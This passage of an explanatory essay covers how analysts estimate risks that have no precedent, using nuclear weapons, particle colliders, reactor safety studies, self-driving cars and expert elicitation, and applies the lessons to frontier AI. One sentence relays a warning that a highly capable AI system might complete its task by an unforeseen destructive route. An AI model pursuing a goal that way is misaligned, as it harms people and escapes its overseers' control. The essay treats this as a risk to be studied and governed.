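# Managing the risks of technologies without precedent, and what that experience offers AI governance

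## What makes a technology's risks unprecedented?

An unprecedented risk is a possible harm of a kind that has not happened before, so no past cases show how likely it is. Nuclear weapons are the usual historical example. In 1945, there was no record of how often nuclear-armed countries destroy one another. The first atomic bombs had about a thousand times the destructive power of earlier weapons, and the United States dropped one on Hiroshima only six years after Einstein's first warning letter to President Roosevelt. *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief from the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute by Nick Beckstead, Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and four colleagues, recounts this history.

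Two academic fields have worked on the problem. Risk research began in the late 1960s, as public concern about new technologies grew. Its engineers, natural scientists, psychologists and social scientists try to establish how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and how people judge it. In the related field of science and technology studies, mainly sociologists, historians and political scientists examine how research and technology come about and who gets to direct them. Both fields are now relevant to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

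### Probability times harm

The word "risk" has several meanings, even among specialists. If a smoker has a 10% chance of lung cancer, people may call the cancer a risk, or the smoking, or the 10%. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson distinguishes these uses in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* (2005) and adds the one that professional analysts prefer, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. If 200 divers each face a 0.1% chance of death, the expected number of deaths is 200 × 0.001 = 0.2. Such figures are convenient because analysts can add them up. An operation with a 1% chance of an accident that kills five people and a 2% chance of one that kills one person has a total risk of 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07 deaths.

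Critics object to defining risk as probability multiplied by harm. A 1 in 1,000 chance that 1,000 people die and a 1 in 10 chance that ten people die both come to one expected death, yet many people think the larger disaster deserves more effort to prevent. The definition also leaves out who bears the danger and who benefits. These disputes about values arise for old technologies as much as for new ones, but with a new technology the probability is also unknown.

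We can estimate the probability of a familiar danger by counting past cases. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died in crashes, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rate changes (it was 1.73 in 1994), but slowly enough that last year's figure is a fair guide to next year's. Andy Stirling, a science-policy scholar and sharp critic of risk assessment, accepts its use in such cases. *Keep it complex* (Stirling, 2010) lists consumer products in normal use, road and airline safety, and the epidemiology of familiar diseases as examples.

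Counting past cases helps estimate a risk only if the next case resembles them. In Hansson's example, crash statistics show how often the airbag in an existing car fails to open. Engineers can also use these statistics for a new model if the design is essentially the same, but they should not rely on them after significant changes.

### What a clean record can prove

Often the record exists but contains no failures. In that case, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If a procedure fails with probability p at each trial, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p at which that chance is only 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n.

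After 100 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 10,000, it could still be as high as 0.03%, and at that rate a million uses would produce about 300 failures. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the formula to fellow surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications.

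Drug regulators reason in the same way. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline shared by regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States, calls for about 100 patients to take a long-term medicine for a full year. If none of them has a serious reaction, the guideline treats this as reasonable assurance that the yearly rate is no more than 3%. It calls for about 1,500 patients in total, enough to exclude a harm that affects more than 1 in 500, and accepts that trials will not characterize reactions rarer than 1 in 1,000. Some of those reactions are discovered only after the drug is on sale, which is tolerable for a side effect that harms one patient at a time.

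Many statisticians dislike seeing an upper bound on a failure rate used as an estimate of that rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for a Bayesian approach, which starts from everything already known about the danger, updates it with the clean record, and reports the whole range of uncertainty instead of a deliberately cautious bound. The paper says it is "better to be candid than conservative". This is good advice when background knowledge is plentiful, but when it is thin, the result depends heavily on the starting assumption. A statistician who begins by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and then sees 100 trials without a failure, will put the chance of failure next time at 1/102, or about 1%. Another standard "neutral" starting point gives about half that. With no trials, both give 50%, a number that contains no information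 about the technology.

Self-driving cars show how long a safety record can take to build. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, used the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as its benchmark. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse than human drivers. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. The fleet would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating a death rate 20% below the human one.

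Waymo reported in September 2026 that its driverless cars had covered over 270 million miles by the end of June, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse. Injury crashes are common enough that this distance provides good evidence about how often they happen. Deaths are much rarer, so comparisons of death rates remain weaker. Analysts also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, so the record doesn't cover driving in general (Quartz, 2026).

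Waymo's July announcements describe a sixth-generation driving system and tests on a new make of car. These changes matter because the rule of three assumes that trials are independent and that the probability of failure stays the same throughout. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, calls this assumption the best possible case, the "invariance of everything", and considers it useful mainly for exposing claims that would be too optimistic even if it held. The message considers it more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the evidence that engineers had before the car went on the road.

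Frontier AI falls far short of meeting this condition. A developer might release 40 models in succession and test each one 250 times, with no disaster in the 10,000 tests. If all the models shared one failure rate, the ceiling on that rate would be 0.03%. If each model has its own rate, only the last 250 tests bear directly on the newest model, and its ceiling rises to 1.2%. The next model has no tests yet, so the formula cannot give a ceiling for it. The developer could instead count each model as one trial, which gives a ceiling of 3/40, or 7.5%. But this assumes that the forty-first model comes from the same population as the first 40, and developers build new models to do what the old ones could not.

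### Risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between "risk", where probabilities can be measured, and "uncertainty", where they can't. Oehmen and Kwakkel (2022) recount in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Ignorance in Engineering Systems Design* that this distinction lost influence from the mid-1950s. Bayesian statisticians treat a probability as a degree of belief, and people can have a degree of belief about anything, so almost every uncertainty could be treated as a risk. Interest in Knight's distinction revived with climate change and the financial crises, when experts disagreed and surprises kept coming.

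Some philosophers still think the distinction makes no practical difference. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics* summarises Dominic Roser's argument that policymakers nearly always have some probability available, and that even a poor one is worth using if it is the best they have. He still defends precaution where probabilities exist. Roser is right that discarding a weak estimate gains nothing, but when two informed groups hold different weak estimates, the dispute is about which one to use.

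Stirling's scheme further distinguishes how much people know about the likelihood of outcomes from how well they can define those outcomes. The table follows his *Inclusive deliberation and scientific expertise*.

| | Outcomes well defined | Outcomes poorly defined |
|---|---|---|
| **Some basis for probabilities** | Risk | Ambiguity |
| **No basis for probabilities** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

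Road deaths are an example of risk in this narrow sense. Injury crashes involving Waymo's cars on the streets they already serve are now another.

A meltdown in a particular type of nuclear reactor is a case of uncertainty. Engineers know what a meltdown is, but most reactor types have never had a serious accident, so Hansson concludes that nobody can estimate its probability from the accident record. The AI counterpart is a catastrophe caused by highly capable AI. In *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, a chapter written for the British government's chief scientific adviser, Beckstead and Ord (2014) discuss a 2012 survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers. The median respondent gave an 8% chance that human-level AI would turn out "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Beckstead and Ord warned against taking the figure at face value because only 29 researchers had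 replied, their expertise was in building AI systems rather than forecasting the effects on society, past predictions about AI had a mixed record, and the answers expressed personal confidence rather than a measured frequency.

Ambiguity is disagreement over which outcomes matter, how to describe them or how to compare them. For example, three regulators may accept the same field data on a genetically modified crop but reach different verdicts because one asks whether the crop is safe, another whether it is worse than what farmers grow now, and a third what the best way of farming would be. AI researchers had a dispute of this kind in 2009, when a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence complained that the public and futurists dwelt on radical long-term outcomes. The panel wanted more attention on nearer, more practical problems. Beckstead and Ord objected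 that the panel had given no reasons for its scepticism and had invited nobody who held the worries it dismissed. The dispute was partly about probabilities and partly about which problems deserved attention.

Ignorance, in Stirling's sense, is not knowing some of the possible outcomes. His standard example is the family of chemicals that includes CFCs, which seemed inert and harmless until scientists found that they were damaging the ozone layer. An earlier assessment could have dealt correctly with every danger on its list and still missed the damage to ozone. Present-day examples are hard to give because once someone can name a danger, not everybody is ignorant of it. The nearest example in AI is the Future of Humanity Institute's warning that a system more capable than people might complete its task by a destructive route that nobody had foreseen. People can already name that general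 worry, though they cannot list the specific routes.

More research does not always move a problem towards the top left of the table. *The policy landscape and challenges of disaster risk financing* reports Stirling's observation that new knowledge often unsettles what people thought they knew.

Analysts of long-range policy often use another term, deep uncertainty, for situations in which the parties do not know or cannot agree on the model (how actions lead to results), the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. The term covers both uncertainty and ambiguity in Stirling's sense, and it emphasizes agreement. A minister may be confident of a forecast and still face deep uncertainty because the people whose consent she needs reject it. Oehmen and Kwakkel make a similar point by sorting engineering decisions by the level of uncertainty and by whether the people concerned share core values.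 Classic risk management suits only one of the six resulting combinations, in which the probabilities are known and people share core values.

### The tuxedo fallacy

Analysts often treat decisions with unknown probabilities or unknown dangers as if they involved calculable risks. Hansson calls this the tuxedo syndrome, or tuxedo fallacy, after the dress of a gambler at a casino. At a fair roulette table, every probability can be calculated. An explorer entering an unmapped jungle knows that there are tigers and poisonous snakes but can only guess at the chance of an attack, and the jungle may also hold dangerous species that nobody has described. Hansson argues that decisions about new technologies are mostly like the explorer's, but that analysts treat them like the gambler's. This creates an illusion of control. Stirling compared energy studies and found that their results differ by orders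 of magnitude, although many of them state little or no uncertainty, which suggests that the habit is widespread.

To avoid the fallacy, a decision-maker should ask whether the experts' estimate of a risk is right. Suppose that experts put the chance of a new medical microbe turning virulent at 1 in 100 million. Almost anyone would accept odds like that, but the figure does not include the chance that the experts are wrong. Hansson thinks this explains some of the disputes in which experts call the public irrational, because the experts are looking at the estimate while the public is looking at the chance that it is wrong. Good engineers already allow for such errors. They fit sprinklers even where the calculated chance of fire seems too low to justify the cost, because the calculation may have left out a cause.

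One objection is that everything carries unknown dangers, so a society that took them all seriously would never act. Hansson accepts this and gives an example. In 1969 the journal *Nature* printed a letter warning that "polywater", a supposed new form of water, might convert all the natural water on Earth into more of itself and end life. Polywater turned out not to exist, but scientists might never have found that out if they had heeded the warning and stopped their experiments.

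He therefore proposes four rough tests for whether an unknown danger deserves weight: whether acting involves clearly more uncertainty than not acting, whether the action is new in kind, whether its effects have no known limit in space or time, and whether it would disturb a complex system that may not recover. Releasing a modified earthworm that would replace the common one meets these tests, but building a second bridge between Sweden and Denmark does not. Physicists used the novelty test to dismiss fears that a new accelerator might create a form of matter that consumes the planet, because particles of equal or higher energy constantly strike the Earth from space.

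Frontier AI is a new kind of technology, and software crosses borders easily. People disagree about the first test because those who expect AI to cure diseases or avert other disasters believe that holding it back would also have unknown harms.

### Why markets and governments neglect such risks

Beckstead and Ord think the benefits of technology have overwhelmingly outweighed its ordinary risks. Over 150 years, average British income rose more than sevenfold and life expectancy doubled from about 40 to 80 years, even after all the accidents along the way. Beckstead and Ord are concerned about harms that this historical record could not include, because a single instance might outweigh all the earlier gains.

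Humans have survived about 2,000 centuries of asteroids, volcanoes and natural plagues. If nature had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping them out in each century, the chance of lasting this long would be (1 − 1/500)²⁰⁰⁰, or less than 2%. The natural risk of extinction is therefore probably lower than 1 in 500 per century. Only survivors can make this calculation, which somewhat weakens the argument. The record for nuclear weapons is shorter than one century and includes the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy later put the odds of war during that crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even".

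The Future of Humanity Institute's brief extends the concern to synthetic biology, geoengineering, distributed manufacturing and artificial general intelligence. It distinguishes these from ordinary technologies on five grounds. They could kill hundreds of millions of people or more. Small states or even private groups may be able to cause such harm, whereas a nuclear bomb needs rare materials that governments can guard. The technologies may develop faster than politics can respond. There are no historical frequencies from which to estimate the risks, so any judgement is partly speculative. Finally, societies cannot learn by trial and error, because the first error may be the catastrophe. This last ground makes the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that a technology is easiest to change when its effects are least known, much more serious.

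Whether a risk is unprecedented depends partly on how it is described. An engineered pandemic would be new because it was engineered, but pandemics have happened before, and the brief draws on smallpox and the Spanish flu. AI has no precedent that close, which makes it the harder case.

Why would anyone neglect dangers this large? The brief gives four reasons:

- Safety from a global catastrophe is a public good. A country that pays for it receives only a small share of the benefit, so each has a motive to leave the expense to others, and for some threats one country that refuses to cooperate is enough to spoil the effort.
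- Risks tend to attract attention after something has happened. In an ordinary market a few far-sighted speculators can still push the price of an unfamiliar risk towards a sensible level. A public good has no such price, and governments have to agree on one.
- The costs of regulation fall on regulators and a few industries, which lobby against it. The benefits are spread thinly over everyone, and when safety measures work they are largely invisible.
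- Many of the people who would benefit are not yet born and have no vote, while politicians face elections every few years.

Commercial pressure adds to this for AI. In a case study printed with Beckstead and Ord's chapter, Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh note that not using geoengineering is a feasible choice and perhaps the default. Other technologies bring short-term profits that give companies strong reasons to pursue them.

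The four reasons explain a tendency that governments have sometimes overcome. In 1987 they agreed to cut CFCs, even though the ozone layer is a clear example of a global public good. But they did so two years after scientists published measurements of the hole above Antarctica, which fits the brief's second reason fairly well.

The brief again multiplies probability by harm to estimate what neglect might cost. It values all future economic activity at $2,000 trillion and assumes a 10% chance, over the century, of a catastrophe that would destroy a tenth of it. The expected loss is $20 trillion, or $200 billion a year. The 10% is based on the views of participants at a 2008 conference on global risks in Oxford, who rated the chance higher than that. With a probability of 1%, the same calculation gives $20 billion a year, and there is no record of past cases that could show which probability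 is right.

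## How can a risk be estimated when the harm has never happened?

Analysts who have no record of an accident must work from other evidence. Engineers combine the failure records of a system's parts. Physicists calculate what the laws of nature allow and look for places in the universe where the same thing has already happened. Other analysts ask experts for probabilities and test how well those experts estimate them.

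### Fault trees and event trees

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the chance of an accident by combining the chances of the smaller failures that could lead to it. A chemical plant may never have exploded, but its pumps, valves and power supplies fail often enough that there are records of those failures.

The method uses two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong and traces what could follow, branching at each safety barrier according to whether it works. A fault tree starts with a failure and traces back to its causes. Causes meet at an "or" gate if any one of them is enough to produce the failure, and the analyst adds their probabilities (a good approximation when all are small). They meet at an "and" gate if they must all occur together, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities.

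Suppose a plant loses its normal cooling once every ten years. It then explodes only if its emergency pump and its automatic shutdown system both fail, and each fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both systems fail together 1 time in 10,000 (1/100 × 1/100), which means one explosion every 100,000 years. Nobody could observe a rate that low at a single plant, but a few thousand tests of each system would give a fair estimate of its failure rate.

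A fault tree for the pump might show that its motor seizes 0.5% of the time, that a maintenance crew has left a valve closed 0.4% of the time, and that the electricity supply is dead 0.1% of the time. These add up to the 1%. If the shutdown system uses the same electricity supply, both barriers fail together whenever the supply does, with probability 0.001. Each barrier also fails for its own reasons with probability 0.009, so both fail this way at once with probability 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The total is 0.001081, or about 1 in 900, which means an expected rate of roughly one explosion every 9,000 years.

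Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it limits how much extra barriers can help. A third barrier with the same 1% failure rate would seem to cut the joint failure rate to 1 in a million, but if it used the same electricity supply, the rate would still be about 1 in 1,000. Giving the pump a separate supply would lower the rate far more. Comparisons like this are the best reason to draw the trees, because they hold even when the individual figures are rough.

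Analysts can easily miss a cause that several failures share, such as a flood, a manufacturer or a maintenance crew. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues complain that published attempts to quantify AI risks tend to neglect such dependencies. A more basic difficulty, they add, is that developers have no complete blueprint of an AI model's internal logic, so an analyst cannot divide the model into parts as one would a chemical plant.

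A fault tree also leaves out every failure path that nobody has thought of. In 2007, a magnet unit for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, exploded during a test because its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces. Four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 had missed it too, as the legal scholar Eric Johnson recounts in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Leaving out a path can only lower the estimated probability, and there is no way to tell from the tree by how much. Engineers have used fault trees for nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle, where later accidents allowed some check on their estimates.

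### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set the air on fire. The explosion could heat the air until nitrogen nuclei fused, and the energy released might heat the neighbouring air enough to keep the reaction going around the world. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Hans Bethe, head of the theory division at Los Alamos, put the probability very low. But when the first bomb exploded in the Trinity test in July 1945, nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

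Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a classified report the following year. A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region gains more energy than it loses, so they compared gains and losses across a range of temperatures. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the gains. In the more pessimistic of their two calculations, any two nitrogen nuclei that touched would react, and every reaction would release 17.7 million electronvolts, the yield of the most energetic outcome they considered. The main loss came from hot electrons, which give off X-rays that escape because air is transparent to them.

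The energy losses were always larger than the gains. The margin narrowed as the temperature rose, but it became thin only at temperatures that would require bombs much larger than those then planned. Even at those temperatures, another process would drain energy from the electrons into light.

For this argument, the physicists needed only an upper limit on the fusion rate. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the reactions and found that fusion was less likely than Teller's group had assumed, which confirmed the limit. In 1979, the physicists Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that igniting the oceans would take 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they contain and a bomb of 20 million megatons. The largest bomb ever tested, in 1961, yielded 50 megatons.

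But the Trinity team did not have those measurements. Even in 1946, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller admitted that their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and they could not completely rule out a more complicated form of burning. Teller had told Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, when the scientists had to extrapolate further from known facts.

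Their report compared energy gains with losses and gave no probability of disaster. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* repeats a story about the physicist Arthur Compton and odds of three in a million. Such a figure would have to come from a judgement about how much to trust the calculation.

### Cosmic rays and colliders

Half a century later, critics asked whether a particle collider might destroy the Earth. Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. The collisions might conceivably create a black hole, tip empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light, or make a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that could turn ordinary matter into more of itself.

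The laboratory had four physicists examine these fears. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues relied partly on theory and partly on the record of cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been colliding for billions of years. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have taken place in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, and none has set off a collapse of empty space. RHIC would add about 2 × 10¹¹. Dividing RHIC's collisions by the natural ones gives an upper limit of about 2 in 10³⁶ on the chance that RHIC would cause such a collapse. Surgeons reason the same way from a run of operations without a death, but their runs are vastly shorter.

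The ceiling holds only if the natural collisions resemble the artificial ones, which is less certain for strangelets. A strangelet made when a cosmic ray hit the Moon would be moving fast and might break up before it could do any harm, whereas a head-on collision between two beams could leave one almost at rest. Three other physicists, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, therefore studied collisions between cosmic rays in open space, some of which also leave slow products. A star would sweep up any such strangelets as it formed, and if it then turned into strange matter, it would look like a supernova. The three physicists used the number of supernovae that astronomers see to derive a ceiling of 2 in a billion for each year that RHIC ran.

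Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged a loophole in this argument too. A strangelet might decay before reaching a star but still last long enough to cause a disaster on Earth. They considered such assumptions far-fetched and based their case on theory. A catastrophe required four conditions, each of which experts considered unlikely: strange matter had to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it had to last, a collision had to be able to make them, and they had to carry a negative charge.

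In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out that an earlier version of the review had claimed very large safety factors based on the Moon's survival, while the later version conceded that all such bounds might fail. He accepted that the flaws in these bounds did not affect the theoretical arguments. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent also criticized the statement by Dar and colleagues that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". A ceiling of 2 in a billion per year adds up to 100% over 500 million years, so the bound would not rule out any probability of disaster over that period.

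CERN faced similar questions about the LHC, and its answers changed. In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001, two teams showed that the LHC might, under certain assumptions. CERN replied in a 2003 report that any such black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a process that theory predicts but no experiment has detected. In 2004, a pioneer of the theory questioned it, and CERN commissioned new work that did not depend on Hawking radiation.

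The resulting report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), by Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, estimated that over 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision have struck the Earth since it formed. Each of the LHC's two main detectors would record about 10¹⁷ collisions, so cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of the whole programme about 100,000 times on Earth and about a billion times on the Sun, which has 10,000 times the surface area.

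Black holes have the same speed problem as strangelets, because one made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the Earth while one made at the LHC might stay. Ellis and colleagues answered in stages:

- Black holes should decay almost immediately, both by Hawking radiation and because anything that particles can make should be able to turn back into particles.
- If they did not decay, most would carry an electric charge. The Earth and the Sun would have stopped the charged ones that cosmic rays made, and both bodies are still here.
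- If they were stable and also neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter for billions of years or be dangerous enough to destroy white dwarfs and neutron stars. These stars are dense enough to stop even neutral black holes, and astronomers can see that they have survived.

The first two stages support each other unusually well. A black hole would lose its charge through a process very similar to Hawking radiation. If physicists are wrong about the radiation, they are probably also wrong about the loss of charge, and the Earth's survival would then be good evidence of safety. Two barriers that share one electricity supply lack this advantage, because a power failure would disable both.

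Johnson suggests that the series of abandoned arguments may be a sign that the research began with its conclusion. Four of the five reviewers worked in CERN's own theory division, and one of them, John Ellis, later called the reviews a "foregone conclusion". Johnson also sees a circularity in relying on Hawking radiation, which the LHC itself might have been the first experiment to confirm. But Ellis explained that he made his remark because every new speculation ran into the same cosmic-ray argument. The final safety case was also much better than the one from 1999, and it improved because outsiders and colleagues kept finding gaps. This history gives little reason to fear the LHC, but it does show that competent physicists can issue a confident assurance despite a gap in the argument behind it.

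### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned that observation into a formula. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is its probability if the argument is flawed. A safety report can provide only the first. Suppose the report gives one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk in that case is 1 in 10,000. The case where the argument is sound contributes 0.999 × one in a billion, or almost exactly one in a billion, to the total risk. The case where it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million. The total is therefore about one in ten million, a hundred times the stated figure, and nearly all of it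 comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

Allowing for error in a risk estimate matters only when the stated probability is very small and the stakes are enormous. The same allowance barely changes an estimate of 10%, and an extra one-in-ten-million chance of a house fire would not concern anybody.

Retraction rates give a rough check on whether 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable allowance for error. Ord and colleagues looked at a large database of biomedical research, where the raw rate was about 6 in 100,000. In one statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all journals faced the same scrutiny as leading ones. Biomedicine may be more error-prone than physics, so the comparison is loose, but many flawed papers are also never retracted. The strangelet calculation by Dar and colleagues had about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step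 would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake.

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into theory, model and calculation, and give examples of failure in each. Lord Kelvin's theory was inadequate because he did not know about radioactivity, and he estimated the age of the Earth at only 20 to 40 million years. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. The model failed at the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954. Los Alamos, which had been right that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because the designers had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman.

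RHIC's safety case also contained a flaw. It took the survival of the Earth and the stars as evidence that collisions are harmless, but as with asteroids and volcanoes, any observer must live on a planet that survived, however common such disasters are. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this in 2005, when the machine had been running for five years. They corrected the argument by taking into account when the Earth formed. If such disasters were common, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. This put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not concealed a serious danger.

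The weakest point of the formula is P(X|not A). Nobody can measure the chance of catastrophe in the event that an unknown mistake lurks in an argument, and the answer depends heavily on what one assumes. With the stated risk at one in a billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the results are:

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10 million |
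| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Ord and colleagues agree that any probability of disaster given a flawed safety argument is a guess, but reply that one can calculate how low it would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of destroying the Earth would have to stay below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues think it too bold to assume so low a value without a separate argument for it.

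At least part of such an argument existed. Jaffe and colleagues had observed that the assumptions needed to invalidate the cosmic-ray bounds would not make dangerous strangelets any more likely. If the evidence from the Moon failed, the theoretical reasons for thinking strangelets harmless would remain. The formula cannot determine how much those reasons are worth, but anyone using it has to state them.

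Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN physicist who worked on the safety review, had a different objection. According to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, he told Ord, "I can apply that estimate of a 1-in-1,000 chance to everything." Ord replied that the method was meant only for experiments that might end humanity. The paper adds that when an act has no plausible way of destroying the world, such as dropping a pencil, not doing it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two fears cancel out. This reasoning works for a pencil but is less helpful for a new technology, where people disagree about whether a proposed route to disaster is plausible.

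A second, independent argument reduces the risk of error. So does having separate teams repeat the calculation and having a "red team" try to prove that the danger is real. Predicting smaller, more frequent accidents can also help, because people can check those predictions against what happens.

### Testing the experts

Many risks have no parts list to analyze and no physical law that sets an upper limit. For these, analysts use structured expert elicitation, a formal procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists. A simple average of their answers gives a careless expert as much influence as a careful one, so Roger Cooke's classical model, developed in the late 1980s, weights experts by their performance on test questions.

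The analyst first writes "seed" questions whose answers the analyst knows but the experts do not. For each question, an expert typically gives three estimates, with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance that the true answer is lower. These estimates divide the possible answers into four bands, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers, or 1, 9, 9 and 1 out of 20.

The calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by luck, fit this pattern at least as badly as the expert being scored. To calculate it, the analyst adds up s × ln(s/p) over the four bands, where s is the share of true answers that fell in a band and p is the expected share, and multiplies the sum by twice the number of questions. A standard statistical table (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom) converts the result into the score. An expert whose results are 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.62,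 while one whose ranges are far too narrow, with results of 5, 5, 5 and 5, scores about 0.00014.

An expert could do well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so a second score rewards narrow ones. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) explains that the weight depends on both scores, and that experts whose calibration falls below a chosen cut-off get no weight. The analyst applies the weights to the experts' answers to the real question. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), for example, the seed questions were about past changes in food prices and the real questions about future ones. The experts answered confidentially, to limit pressure from their peers.

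The method has had some success in tests. Cooke and his colleague Louis Goossens found that experienced teachers at a technical training institution outscored their students on technical questions, which suggests that the scores detect real expertise. They also compared ways of combining experts' judgments in 45 studies, where Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 and also beat the single best expert in 27. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the comparison favoured Cooke's method, because it used the method's own scoring rule and scored the results on the same questions that had set the weights. Researchers have since run fairer tests, which set the weights on some of the seed questions and score them on the rest. Performance weights usually keep an advantage in these tests, though a smaller one.

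The calibration score also assumes that the seed questions are independent. An expert who misjudges the price of butter will probably misjudge the price of cheese, so 20 questions about dairy products contain less information than 20 unrelated ones. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction.

The greatest difficulty with an unprecedented risk is finding suitable seed questions. The best ones come from the same field as the real question and concern events that have not yet happened. Such questions are easy to find for food prices, which have decades of history and new figures every month. When a technology has never caused a catastrophe, the analyst must ask about neighbouring subjects or smaller events instead. Even then, an AI researcher might predict next year's test scores very well and still be a poor judge of the chance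 of disaster.

Twenty questions are also far too few to test judgements about very rare events. An analyst can use them to check whether outcomes an expert gives a 5% chance happen about that often. Checking in the same way whether the expert can tell one in a million from one in a thousand would take millions of questions with known answers.

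## How accurate have such estimates been?

Nuclear reactors offer the best check on these methods. In 1975, engineers published a detailed estimate of the chance of a meltdown. No American reactor of the usual commercial type had yet had one. By the end of 2021, the world's reactors had run for a combined total of more than 19,000 years.

### The Reactor Safety Study

A US government study calculated in 1957 that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. Officials polled experts, who put the chance of such an accident in the range of one in a million per reactor-year. But the officials conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

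In 1972, the Atomic Energy Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to calculate the probability with fault trees and event trees. Some officials hoped the trees would prove reactors safe, according to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a history of the project by the commission's successor, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The work took about 60 people three years, and the NRC published it as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often known by its report number, WASH-1400.

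Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. That meant a 1 in 200 chance of a melt each year among the 100 reactors expected by about 1980. The team thought most meltdowns would kill nobody. It put the yearly chance that any of the 100 plants would have an accident killing 1,000 people at one in a million, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many. It said these probabilities might be wrong by a factor of 5 in either direction. The team admitted that nobody could prove its list of accident paths complete, but thought a missing path was unlikely to change the total significantly.

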